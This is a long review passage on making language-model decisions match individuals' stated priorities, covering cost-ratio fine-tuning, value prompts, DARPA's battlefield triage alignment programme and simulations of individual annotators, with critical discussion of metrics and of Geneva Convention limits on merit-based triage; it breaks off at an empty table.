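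Some users need a small model, for instance because patient data can't leave the building, but small models were the ones that didn't follow the stated ratio. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tried to fix this with fine-tuning. They used six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and turned rows from 20 public data sets into short descriptions. One described a student who had passed no courses in two semesters, and the model had to decide whether to offer support. Unnecessary support would cost 100, and failing to help a student who then dropped out would cost 1,000.

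Each model first estimated the probability from the description alone. Then, in a new conversation, it saw both the description and the costs, and gave a probability and a decision. When the models answered without first working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the costs are not evidence of whether a student will drop out.

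For training, the researchers paired the model's own original probability with the decision that followed from it under the stated costs, without using the true outcomes. The training therefore teaches the model to apply whatever costs the prompt contains, but not to predict better or to adopt any particular person's priorities. In principle, one adapter could serve a whole hospital, with each clinician's ratio in the prompt.

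After this training, every model contradicted itself less often. The improvement carried over well to new subjects. For five of the six models, the error rate on subjects absent from training was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. The improvement carried over less well to new framings of the decision. The researchers had described the same costs in eight ways, including as insurance, bets and plain ratios. When they left a whole class of framings out of training, 16% to 43% of decisions in that class still contradicted the model's stated probability.

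A second version of the training taught the models to write out the calculation. Three of them then made errors on fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings. But on unfamiliar classes, three models did worse than they had with only a prompt to reason step by step and no training. I think they had partly learned to recognise the layout of the problem instead of the rule. The step-by-step prompt alone had cut the error rates of three of the larger models to between 5% and 8%, so it is worth trying before any training.

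Fine-tuning was most useful for teaching the models to notice when a cost was missing. In half of a further set of cases, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length. Before fine-tuning, models answering directly correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning, they did so in 85% to 99.7%. A real clinician's stated priorities will often not cover the case at hand, and a model that notices the gap can ask about it instead of falling back on its default. But after the same training, the models misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of complete cases, so the researchers had one model check for gaps and pass the complete cases to another.

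### Priorities in words

Most people would describe their priorities in words and could not say what ratio they use. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tested prompts listing the values a person holds most strongly and found that they worked better when they also listed values to rank lower. Without the second list, the rank correlation between the answers and the person's profile fell from 0.363 to 0.295, and even the higher figure is far from close agreement. The second list plausibly helps because a patient who says they value a long life tells the model little until they say what they would give up for it.

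Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how much a patient's words change a recommendation. He gave four models two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology, and added either one of 12 statements, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or no preference. Each model recommended a treatment and scored how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. All four models reported taking the patient's values into account every time, but on average a statement moved the score by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum shift, which agrees with the index Basu reports elsewhere, although his text gives the range as 3% to 7%.

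It is hard to say whether these shifts are too small. The average includes four of the 12 statements that Basu did not expect to affect aggressiveness, because they concerned things such as how simple a plan should be. No doctors rated how far the recommendations ought to have moved, and the models scored their own answers. The direction of the shifts is more informative. The other eight statements should have pushed the score up or down. DeepSeek-R1's score moved in the expected direction for all eight, GPT-5.2's and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's for six each, and Gemini 3 Pro's for five.

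Basu also tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2 on the cardiology case, and none produced a statistically significant improvement. The best two each raised the number of correct directions from four to five out of eight. One had the model score each option against several criteria, and the other had it declare its default values first. Having the model list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its response to them.

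Instructions can fail more completely when they conflict with the role a model is playing. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic. The sympathetic defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, while the unsympathetic one mocked the tribunal. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but the judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction more often. GPT-4o followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy.

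Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its decisions still didn't differ significantly between the two defendants. Its explanations often mentioned the good defendant's remorse and then dismissed it. Precedent also stopped affecting its decisions, though the prompt hadn't asked for that. This brought its overall rate of upholding convictions closer to the judges', so a researcher who looked only at that rate would have counted the prompt as a success.

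Telling GPT-4o to adopt a judicial philosophy worked no better. The researchers used the version of the case with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, where GPT-4o had upheld the conviction in all 25 runs. They gave it an essay by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about a case, and asked how each would decide this one. It predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when they told it to adopt each philosophy and decide the case itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to be a legal realist, who thinks that judges do and should look beyond the rules, it discussed the realities of war but reached the same verdict.

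Only one prompt, which cast the model as a legal scholar assessing whether the trial court had been right, led it to treat sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants differently. Posner and Saran regard this as bringing the model closer to the human judges, but by their own description it agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of the human judges' tendency.

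They later ran the basic experiment on newer models, some of which did respond to sympathy, but did not repeat the steering prompts. It is therefore unclear whether current models would resist them as GPT-4o did. The difference between the instructions may also be a simpler explanation for the contrast with triage than the model's age. A cost ratio specifies exactly how much weight each error gets, while "consider sympathy" gives no amount and would have a judge do something judges are not supposed to do.

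### Preferences applied in the wrong place

A stated preference can also have too much influence. Someone who likes jokes in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to an insurance company. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) gave models a list of a user's preferences and a task for which some of them were unsuitable. When asked only which preferences to apply, Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones on one benchmark. When asked to write the response, it used them anyway. Another model rated how strongly the responses reflected the unsuitable preferences, and the average was 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

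The obvious fix is to have the model decide first and then write, all in one response. This helped, but the decisions themselves got worse. Ministral-3-8B had correctly rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences when that was its only task, and now rejected 19%. To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly each model leaned towards "apply" over "suppress" at the moment of decision:

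s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress).

Telling a model that it would have to write a personalised answer afterwards raised s for suitable and unsuitable preferences alike. The models could still tell the two kinds of preference apart about as well as before, but they were more likely to apply both. Telling a model that it would have to write a fixed, meaningless sentence had little effect or lowered s. More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, had a leakage score of 8.04 with little reasoning and 8.06 with a lot.

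The triage study told the models to answer only yes or no. According to Jang and colleagues, this arrangement is the most favourable for a clean decision. A medical assistant that decides while composing a reply to a worried patient may follow its doctor's ratio less precisely. It may also apply the ratio to questions where the doctor would weigh things differently, such as whether to order another scan. These studies tested neither possibility directly.

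Two remedies worked reasonably well. The first estimated the average rise in s on separate cases and subtracted it before each decision. The second made the decision in a separate query and gave the model the result when it wrote the answer. With the separate query, Gemma's leakage score on the first benchmark fell from 9.44 to 1.06, and the model reflected the suitable preferences as well as before. On the second benchmark, where models had been worse at recognising unsuitable preferences, scores for the four models stayed between about 4.5 and 6.2.

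## Scoring options against a decision profile: DARPA's battlefield triage programme

A medic with several casualties has to weigh factors that a single cost ratio can't express, such as who set off the bomb, who belongs to the medic's own unit and whether it is safe to stay. In the Moment, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), scores a medic on several such attributes and builds systems that decide according to those scores. It also tests whether medics would hand decisions over to such a system.

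DARPA set out the plan for In the Moment in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). The programme is about decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is correct, so developers can't judge a system in the usual way, by comparing its answers with the correct ones. DARPA took its alternative from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the boundary of an organ slightly differently, so researchers accept a computer-drawn boundary if it falls within the spread of the human ones. In the Moment would collect triage decisions from trusted people and see where an algorithm's decisions fell among them. Triage professionals would then look at decisions from an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one and a human, without knowing which was which, and say whom they would delegate to. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust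 as this willingness to delegate.

According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Soar Technology and Raytheon BBN would measure people's attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the systems, and CACI would run the evaluation. Most of the published results therefore come from organisations that DARPA paid to make the idea work. In 2023 Turek, the programme's manager, expected people to be able to override the algorithm. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the aim of the second phase, which began in April 2025, as "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which the system decides without supervision.

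### Describing a medic in four numbers

The current profile has four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define roughly as follows:

| Attribute | How far the medic prioritises |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Patients who bear less moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | Patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
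| Personal safety | The medic's own safety when danger threatens |
| Search or stay | Looking for more casualties over treating those already found |

The researchers score a medic by presenting short scenarios, called probes, that force a choice involving one attribute. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the measurement developed over earlier rounds, which used other attributes, such as the preference for saving the most lives. A medic who scores high on that preference may treat several moderately injured people before one who is critically injured.

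The researchers first tried to summarise each person by one number per attribute. In an internal test, this produced alignment scores of only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions that they had constructed to match the target ideally. An average also hides a lot. Two medics can both average 0.5, one by choosing a middling option every time and the other by swinging between extremes. The team therefore smoothed each person's answers into a probability curve, P, and compared it with the system's curve, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

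JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q).

Here KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M) over values drawn from P. The divergence is zero when the curves are identical and grows as they separate. Smoothing doesn't make up for missing data. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile requires 30 to 50 probes per person and scenario, but one round used about 12 per attribute and the next used six per scenario.

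A profile from a text questionnaire might also fail to predict what a medic does in a real emergency. McVay and colleagues tested this in virtual reality, where participants could move around and choose their actions more freely. They report that the questionnaire scores predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and responses to threats, though their slides give no effect sizes. This is some evidence that people's attributes hold in unfamiliar situations, but a model with the same profile could still behave differently.

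### From naming an attribute to scoring the options

The first systems named the attribute in the prompt. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists. The scenarios covered six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, and each option showed a high or low level of an attribute. The system prompt defined one attribute and described how a person with a high or low level of it behaves.

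Hu and colleagues improved on this by asking the model for five answers with the high prompt and five with the low prompt. If the target was high, each answer from the high prompt added a point to the option it chose, and each answer from the low prompt subtracted one. Suppose a model picks option A over option B three times out of five with the high prompt and all five times with the low one. A gets 3 − 5 = −2 points and B gets 2 − 0 = 2, so the system chooses B. The subtraction removes the model's lean towards A, which is present with both prompts.

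With Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, accuracy on low targets was 50.6% without a profile, 76.1% with the prompt and 86.4% with the subtraction as well. Accuracy on high targets improved similarly. Prompting didn't help Falcon-7B, a smaller model. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers had designed the labels to be obvious to people. Targets could only be high or low, so the system couldn't represent a medic who cares a little about desert.

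ALIGN, the software that produced the example of the thief, lets a user run several such systems on the same scenario and compare their prompts and answers. Ravichandran and colleagues used it to test newer models on the same triage data. Models without a profile scored almost exactly 50%, because a model that makes the same choice for high and low targets is right on one of the two. The best prompted model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 75.3%. Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value, scored 82.6%. The ranking is uncertain because some attributes had very few scenarios. Protocol focus, on which Kaleido scored 100%, had three.

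Kaleido rates the options, and a separate rule chooses among them. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same separation to general language models. Its method, few-shot comparative regression, has three steps.

First, software retrieves the five scenarios most similar to the new one from a set that people have already scored, making sure that the five cover every level of the attribute. These examples, which are not the medic's own past decisions, show the model what a low or high score looks like.

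Next, the model receives the definition of one attribute, the five examples and all the options in the new scenario. For each option it writes a sentence of reasoning and then a score from 0 to 100. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks whether to end a relationship amicably or "burn all bridges". The amicable option scores 83 for care and the other scores 0. The model repeats this for every attribute in the profile. The researchers can also run each query five times and average the scores.

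The last step is ordinary arithmetic. Software divides the scores by 100 and chooses the option closest to the medic's target:

d = √((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …),

where s₁, s₂, … are an option's scores and t₁, t₂, … are the target values.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A medic has a target of 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. Option A is to treat a soldier from a neighbouring unit who tried to stop an attack, and option B is to treat a civilian bystander.

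| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from (0.8, 0.2) | Distance from (0.8, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: the soldier | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Option B: the bystander | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

For option A the distance is √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41, and for option B it is √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32, so the software chooses B. Treating the soldier (option A) fits the medic's merit focus better, but it shows much more affiliation focus than the medic has. For a second medic with a target of (0.8, 0.5), the software would choose A. It only has to repeat the distance calculation with the stored scores, without running the model again.

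The model is not given the medic's target, so it can't apply that target too strongly, as models did with preferences in a prompt. The scores can still cause side effects. If a model tends to rate soldiers from the medic's own unit as more deserving, a profile with high merit focus will favour them too, whatever its target for affiliation.

The distance rule also penalises an option as much for exceeding a target as for falling short of it. With a merit target of 0.8 and no other attributes, an option that scores 0.7 beats one that scores 1.0, although a medic who favours deserving patients would presumably choose the second. A target of 0.5 favours middling options, so it doesn't express indifference to an attribute. To do that, the builder has to leave the attribute out or give it less weight. In the example above, if affiliation counts only a quarter as much as merit in the sum of squares,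 the distances become 0.22 and 0.30, and the rule selects option A for the first medic. Adams and colleagues list such weights as future work.

### How accurate the scoring was

*Steerable Pluralism* uses two benchmarks, neither of them about triage. The first consists of morally loaded questions from Reddit, with chatbot replies that crowdworkers had marked for six values: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The second contains ordinary requests to a chatbot, each with two replies that people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The correct choice was the reply whose human ratings were closest to the target, and the researchers left out ties.

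Because the scores were stored, they could test every possible combination of target values, 117,649 on the first benchmark. The prompted models needed a new run for each target, so they compared the two methods on samples of 60 and 50 targets. The figures below are percentages of correct choices when each system combines five answers. Guessing between two replies would get 50%.

| Benchmark | Model | Target described in the prompt | Scoring and distance rule |
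|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3B | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Moral questions | Llama 70B | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Chatbot replies | Llama 3B | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Chatbot replies | Llama 70B | 57.2 | 68.4 |

Scoring did best in every comparison, but 59% on the moral questions is poor. The targets were arbitrary combinations of numbers, and many were probably almost equally far from both replies, so a small error in one score changed the choice. The crowdworkers' markings were also rough, because each reply had only three annotations. A real medic's profile might be easier or harder to match.

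Kaleido did about as well as the prompted models overall. Its accuracy hardly depended on the number of attributes in the target, but was only slightly better than guessing. It scored much higher, 82.6%, on triage scenarios with one attribute and a high or low target, which suggests that results from such simple tests poorly predict accuracy on more detailed profiles.

The prompted models did better with few attributes. With all five attributes of the chatbot benchmark, they were no more accurate than guessing, and their accuracy also dropped considerably with all six moral values. Scoring also became less accurate with more attributes, but it stayed above guessing. One likely reason is that each attribute adds scoring errors. If two options are equal in loyalty, loyalty shouldn't affect the choice, but it will if the model scores them 0.4 and 0.6. Kitware has since added a step that predicts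 which attributes are relevant to a given decision.

Adams and colleagues also tested whether the examples explained the advantage of scoring. Adding them to the scoring prompt raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points. Giving the prompted models five solved cases with the correct choice for the target left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from scoring the options instead of choosing between them. Scoring also worked about equally well for targets that were high on every attribute and targets that were low on every attribute, while prompted models did poorly on the low ones. Training had biased them toward caring, helpful replies, and a sentence in the prompt did not fully override that bias.

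Scoring is slow. On one graphics processor, the small Llama model took about 8 seconds per moral question with the target in the prompt, 131 with scoring and 221 with scoring repeated five times. Stored scores can be reused for a different medic, but each new casualty needs new scores. A field system would need faster hardware or a way to score the attributes in parallel.

For triage itself, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, report that scoring improved alignment by 31% on average over a model without a profile. They measured alignment as

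1 − |average attribute value of the chosen options − target|.

This measure can give a perfect score to a system that disagrees with the person on every decision. Suppose a medic has an affiliation target of 0.5 because she favours her own unit in half of the scenarios. A system that favours it only in the other half also averages 0.5. Accuracy on her individual decisions would be a better test.

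Attributes don't give a model medical skill either. In *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making* (2025), Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues had a model sort simulated casualties into the standard urgency categories. Without instructions, its results resembled none of the three triage protocols tested, and it tended to underrate severity. Putting a protocol in the prompt helped, and adding solved examples helped further. But with two of the protocols, the model now marked more of the patients who could wait as needing immediate treatment.

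The programme's researchers have tried other methods and subjects. In *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, Molineaux, Weber and colleagues used case-based reasoning, which retrieves and adapts earlier decisions. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) compares a case-based system with a version of Hu and colleagues' prompts on insurance decisions. Kitware is now working on cyber defence, where the trade-offs are between keeping data confidential, intact and available.

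### Whether medics would delegate

In the first full trial that Cohn and colleagues describe, 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians and paramedics, rated anonymous decision-makers. How closely a decision-maker matched the participant did not significantly predict trust on either attribute tested, saving the most lives or preserving quality of life. For the next study, the researchers added injury severity scores to make the scenarios clearer and showed participants the options that the system had rejected. In that study, alignment with the participant predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life.

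The team later recalculated the profiles, using answers from a larger group of people as a reference, and reanalysed the same study. Alignment now predicted trust on both attributes. The new method may well be more accurate, but the researchers developed it after seeing that alignment on quality of life had not predicted trust. The result is weak evidence until it is replicated in a new sample.

In a newer study, McVay and colleagues analysed responses from 64 military medical personnel. Most of their recruits were combat medics. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then selected the targets closest to and furthest from that person's profile. Participants saw decisions made with each target and by a baseline model without one, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. Trust correlated positively with alignment, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several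 at once, and both correlations were statistically significant.

Correlations of this size mean that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. Comparing the closest and furthest profiles should make the relationship look stronger than it would among ordinary colleagues, who mostly differ less. Medics' trust in these systems evidently depended largely on other things, perhaps including the medical quality of the decisions or the medics' own general tendency to trust.

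The delegation result is more striking. Participants who had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which is Kitware's stated goal for the second phase. The two results are compatible, because a medic who trusts one system slightly more will choose it every time. But the baseline had no profile, so the 85% doesn't show how often medics would prefer a system aligned to their own profile over one aligned to a colleague's, which would be the equivalent of a swap control. McVay and colleagues do report that preference for the aligned system increased with alignment, so the match with the individual seems to have had some effect.

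People without medical training also put more trust in systems that agreed with them. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 263 civilians in which agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Leaving out the explanation multiplied those odds by 0.64, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Explanations had the most effect on participants who already agreed with the decision, which is a little worrying if explanations are meant to help people catch mistakes.

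British researchers ran a related trial in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, describes the procedure but gives no results. The researchers measured participants' attributes on a computer and then in virtual reality. An AI system played a lead medic whose priorities were similar or opposed to the participant's, and participants decided whether they would delegate to this medic. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

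Hiding the AI's involvement isolates the effect of the decisions, but a medic in the field would know that an AI was making them. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to a machine. The blinded results could therefore be too high or too low.

Willingness to delegate also doesn't show that delegating is wise. DARPA's *When should machines decide* describes the aim as AI that people can trust and "not be foolish to do so". A medic who unfairly favours his own unit may trust a system more because it does the same. A medic could also have good reason to use a system whose priorities differ from his own. Herrmann (2026) argues in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that trusting an agent with every possible problem requires an almost perfect match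 of values, but that delegating a particular kind of problem can be rational despite a substantial mismatch if the agent is more accurate or can do more. For example, a system that is much better at recognising internal bleeding might be worth using even if its merit focus is slightly wrong.

### What an auditor can read, and what the profile leaves out

Scoring makes a profile much easier to inspect than a general description in a prompt. An auditor can read the target, each option's score and the reason given for it, then recalculate the choice by hand. If a decision looks wrong, the auditor can tell whether the target was wrong, the model misjudged an option or the distance rule combined accurate scores badly. The written reasons are a weaker guide, as models' explanations generally are, so it is better to compare the scores with those experienced medics give the same options.

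*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that makes this kind of checking easier. In its main example, a clinician sets up triage scores for simulated patients. The clinician can open a group of borderline patients, read the criteria and fixed rules that placed them there, and enter the right score for some of them. As the clinician refines the rules, the tool tracks how far the model's scores are from the clinician's.

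The profile is easy to read, but none of the programme's four current attributes measures how badly a patient is hurt. In the worked example, the distance rule would choose the bystander even if the soldier were dying, unless the soldier's injuries affected one of the two scores. The same problem appears in the programme's own material. The triage poster by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues opens with a man who has set off a bomb and is bleeding massively from the abdomen, while one of his victims is bleeding moderately from the arm. The baseline model treats the bomber because his wound is more urgent. With a high target for merit focus, which the poster calls moral judgment, the system treats the victim.

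Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded receive treatment. A system that delays a bomber's treatment because he is to blame would therefore break the law of war as well as ordinary medical ethics. Affiliation focus raises the same objection. In another of the poster's scenarios, the rules require the medic to treat Americans and others neutrally. The baseline model cites the rules and treats a wounded adversary, while a system with a target of 90 out of 100 for ingroup bias treats a soldier from the medic's own unit. The soldier's internal injuries might justify this on medical grounds, but the system's stated reason is his closer group affiliation.

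There is still a reasonable case for measuring these attributes, because medics differ in them and a written score can reveal a bias that might otherwise go unnoticed. But finding a bias in a medic is no reason to copy it into a machine that may treat many more patients than the medic could. Copying a medic's profile could also make responsibility harder to assign. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes the concern that moral culpability is unclear when an AI's decision leads to a death. Here the medic who supplied the profile, the team that defined the scale and the commander who approved the system could each blame the others.

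Because the decision rule is separate, software could first remove every option that breaks the rules or gives a less urgent patient priority, and calculate distances only for the rest. Merit focus would then affect only choices between patients with equally urgent needs. Even there, the Geneva rule does not allow a medic to prefer a patient for being more deserving, so a military system would probably have to leave merit focus out.

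## Showing the model past judgments: simulating individual evaluators

DARPA's scoring systems can describe a medic only by attributes that the researchers chose beforehand. With few-shot examples, the model works directly from the person's past decisions, so it doesn't need a list of attributes. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* on people who compare chatbot replies for a living. AI companies use such comparisons to train and rank their models, and they increasingly have a language model make the comparisons, usually to match the average evaluator. *PERSONAJUDGE* tried to match each evaluator separately.

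Thirty-two trained annotators read conversations and compared two possible replies to each. In one task, they chose the more helpful reply or "neutral". In the other, they judged which reply was more harmless. Each task had 21 annotators, including ten who did both. Each annotator made 100 judgments per task, for a total of 4,200. Three annotators judged each conversation.

Software logged each evaluator's clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Afterwards, the evaluators watched a replay of their own session and explained aloud how they had decided. For each person and task, the researchers kept 60 judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. Each prompt held one, two, four or eight examples, with the spoken explanations, the logs, both or neither. Testing these combinations on four models made 64 configurations.

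### Two questions for each judgment

The system splits every judgment into two rounds. In the first, the model predicts only whether the person would have a preference. The examples for this round are split as evenly as possible between cases where the person was neutral and cases where they chose a reply. If the model predicts no preference, the answer is "neutral". Otherwise, the model predicts in the second round which reply the person would prefer. This round uses only examples in which the person chose a reply, balanced between choices of A and choices of B.

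Balanced examples discourage the model from repeating the most common label, but they also hide how often the person is neutral. The first round contains four neutral examples out of eight whether the person is neutral in 80% of cases or 20%. The researchers skipped this round for two evaluators who hardly ever chose neutral on helpfulness.

### What the examples added

Without any examples, the models matched an evaluator's judgment 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. With examples, they matched 48.0% and 51.0% of the time, averaged over all 64 configurations. The rows below show how these rates varied with the number and kind of examples, each averaged over everything else that varied.

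| Prompt | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| One example | 44.4 | 49.1 |
| Two examples | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| Four examples | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Eight examples | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Judgments only | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Judgments and logs | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Judgments, reasons and logs | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Judgments and reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |

A single example was no better than none, and going from four to eight made almost no difference. The spoken reasons helped most, probably because they state what the evaluator was looking for. A prompt with reasons therefore describes the evaluator as well as giving examples. Making a judgment took an evaluator just under a minute, but explaining it took another four and a half to five minutes, so eight explained judgments took about 45 minutes.

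The logs took no extra work to collect, but they lowered accuracy. They were long lists of raw events with screen coordinates and times, so it is hard to tell from them why someone preferred a reply. A short summary, such as how long the person spent on each reply, might work better.

The best configuration He and colleagues recommend is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken reasons. It reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points above the same model without examples. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose it from 64 configurations using the same test judgments. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three configurations were significantly better than no examples on harmlessness, and none were on helpfulness.

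The choice of examples may matter too. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to predict how individual annotators label texts, selected examples according to the labels each annotator had given. This seemed to help models match the annotator's use of a numerical scale, but the results were not conclusive. He et al. used only one random draw of examples per evaluator and configuration, so they could not measure how much their results depended on the draw.

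### Whether the gain is personal

Examples can help a model simply by showing it how the task works. To check for this, the researchers ran a swap control, in which they scored the predictions a configuration had made from a colleague's examples against the target evaluator's answers on the same conversations. On harmlessness, accuracy was 47.7% with the target evaluator's own examples and 45.0% with a colleague's. On helpfulness, it was 51.5% and 47.1%. Both differences were statistically significant, so it matters whose examples the model gets.

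On helpfulness, however, a colleague's examples seem to have done worse than no examples at all. The person's own examples improved on no examples by only 1.4 points on average, so much of the 4.4-point gap may come from the harm done by the colleague's examples.

He and colleagues also tested the simulations on judgments where the evaluator disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged the conversation. These made up 20.2% of judgments on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness. A system that always predicts the majority view gets all of these wrong. The simulations got 36.7% and 36.0% right, which He and colleagues describe as accuracy that group-level information could not provide. But random guessing among three labels would get 33.3% right, so the result is much less impressive than a comparison with the majority system's zero suggests.

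The researchers also found that the simulations departed from the majority more often when the evaluator did, by 11.7 and 14.7 percentage points. Differences between the conversations could partly explain this. An evaluator can only be in the minority when the vote was two to one, while many of the comparison cases were unanimous and presumably easier. A model given no information about the evaluator might also depart from the majority more often on the contested conversations. The swap control is better evidence because it compares predictions for the same conversations.

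The strongest baseline always guessed each person's most frequent label, ignoring the replies. On average, the simulations scored 1.9 points below it on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a typical configuration would not clearly have improved on this baseline. The recommended configuration scored about eight or nine points above it on both tasks, but the same reservation about how the researchers chose that configuration applies.

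The balanced examples may be part of the reason. Evaluators chose neutral in 43.9% of harmlessness judgments, while the models chose it in only 1% to 2% without examples and 10% to 20% with them. Stating in the prompt how often the person chooses neutral might close some of this gap with almost no extra effort.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found a similar result for users of a personalised research tool, which searches the literature and writes reports. Four models received six solved examples and the papers, actions and highlights that the user had seen, and predicted whether the user had liked a given output. None did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would be right two thirds of the time because the test set had two liked outputs for every disliked one.

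### Who is hard to simulate

Average accuracy for individual evaluators ranged from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness and from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness. Evaluators who often chose neutral were harder to simulate, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation between neutral choices and accuracy was −0.89, compared with −0.27 on harmlessness. Without examples, the four models matched one evaluator on 5% to 18% of harmlessness judgments, which suggests that this person chose neutral most of the time. Accuracy for this evaluator rose to 77.5% with four examples and then fell to 60.7% with eight.

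People who often disagreed with their colleagues were also harder to simulate. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Using 46 data sets and 15 algorithms trained to predict individual ratings, they found consistently larger errors for people who disagreed more with others. They didn't include prompted language models, because early trials had found that approach too expensive and no more accurate. The pattern is a problem for simulating individuals, because a model of the majority is good enough for people who usually agree with it, and an individual simulation would be most useful for those who don't.

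Lowmanstone and colleagues also found that algorithms were not significantly better at predicting the judgments of people who had supplied more ratings. That fits the plateau after four examples, but because it compares different people, it doesn't show that extra ratings from the same person would be useless.

Ten evaluators did both Amazon tasks, so the researchers could check whether people who were easy to simulate on one were also easy to simulate on the other. The correlation for accuracy was only 0.18, while the correlation for how often a person chose neutral was 0.73. With only ten people, the true correlation for accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.7. Still, a builder who has validated a simulation of someone on one task has no good reason to trust it on another without a new test. The researchers also always drew a simulation's examples and test cases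 from the same task, so the study doesn't show how well the method works under distribution shift.

It is also unclear how much improvement is possible, because He and colleagues didn't ask the evaluators to repeat any judgments and so had no test-retest ceiling.

### A small model for each person

Chatbot replies are hard to compare partly because two texts can differ in many ways. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested few-shot examples on simpler decisions. It used existing data from 132 people, who had each made 40 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The descriptions gave only each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis.

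For each respondent, the researchers showed a language model 20 of these decisions and had it predict the other 20 as if it were that person. For comparison, they fitted two conventional models to the 20 decisions the language model had been shown: a decision tree, which sorts cases with at most four yes-or-no questions in a row, and a small neural network. They ran everything twice, once with a forced choice and once with data in which respondents could also flip a coin. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

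| Model | Forced choice, no examples | Forced choice, 20 examples | With coin flip, no examples | With coin flip, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
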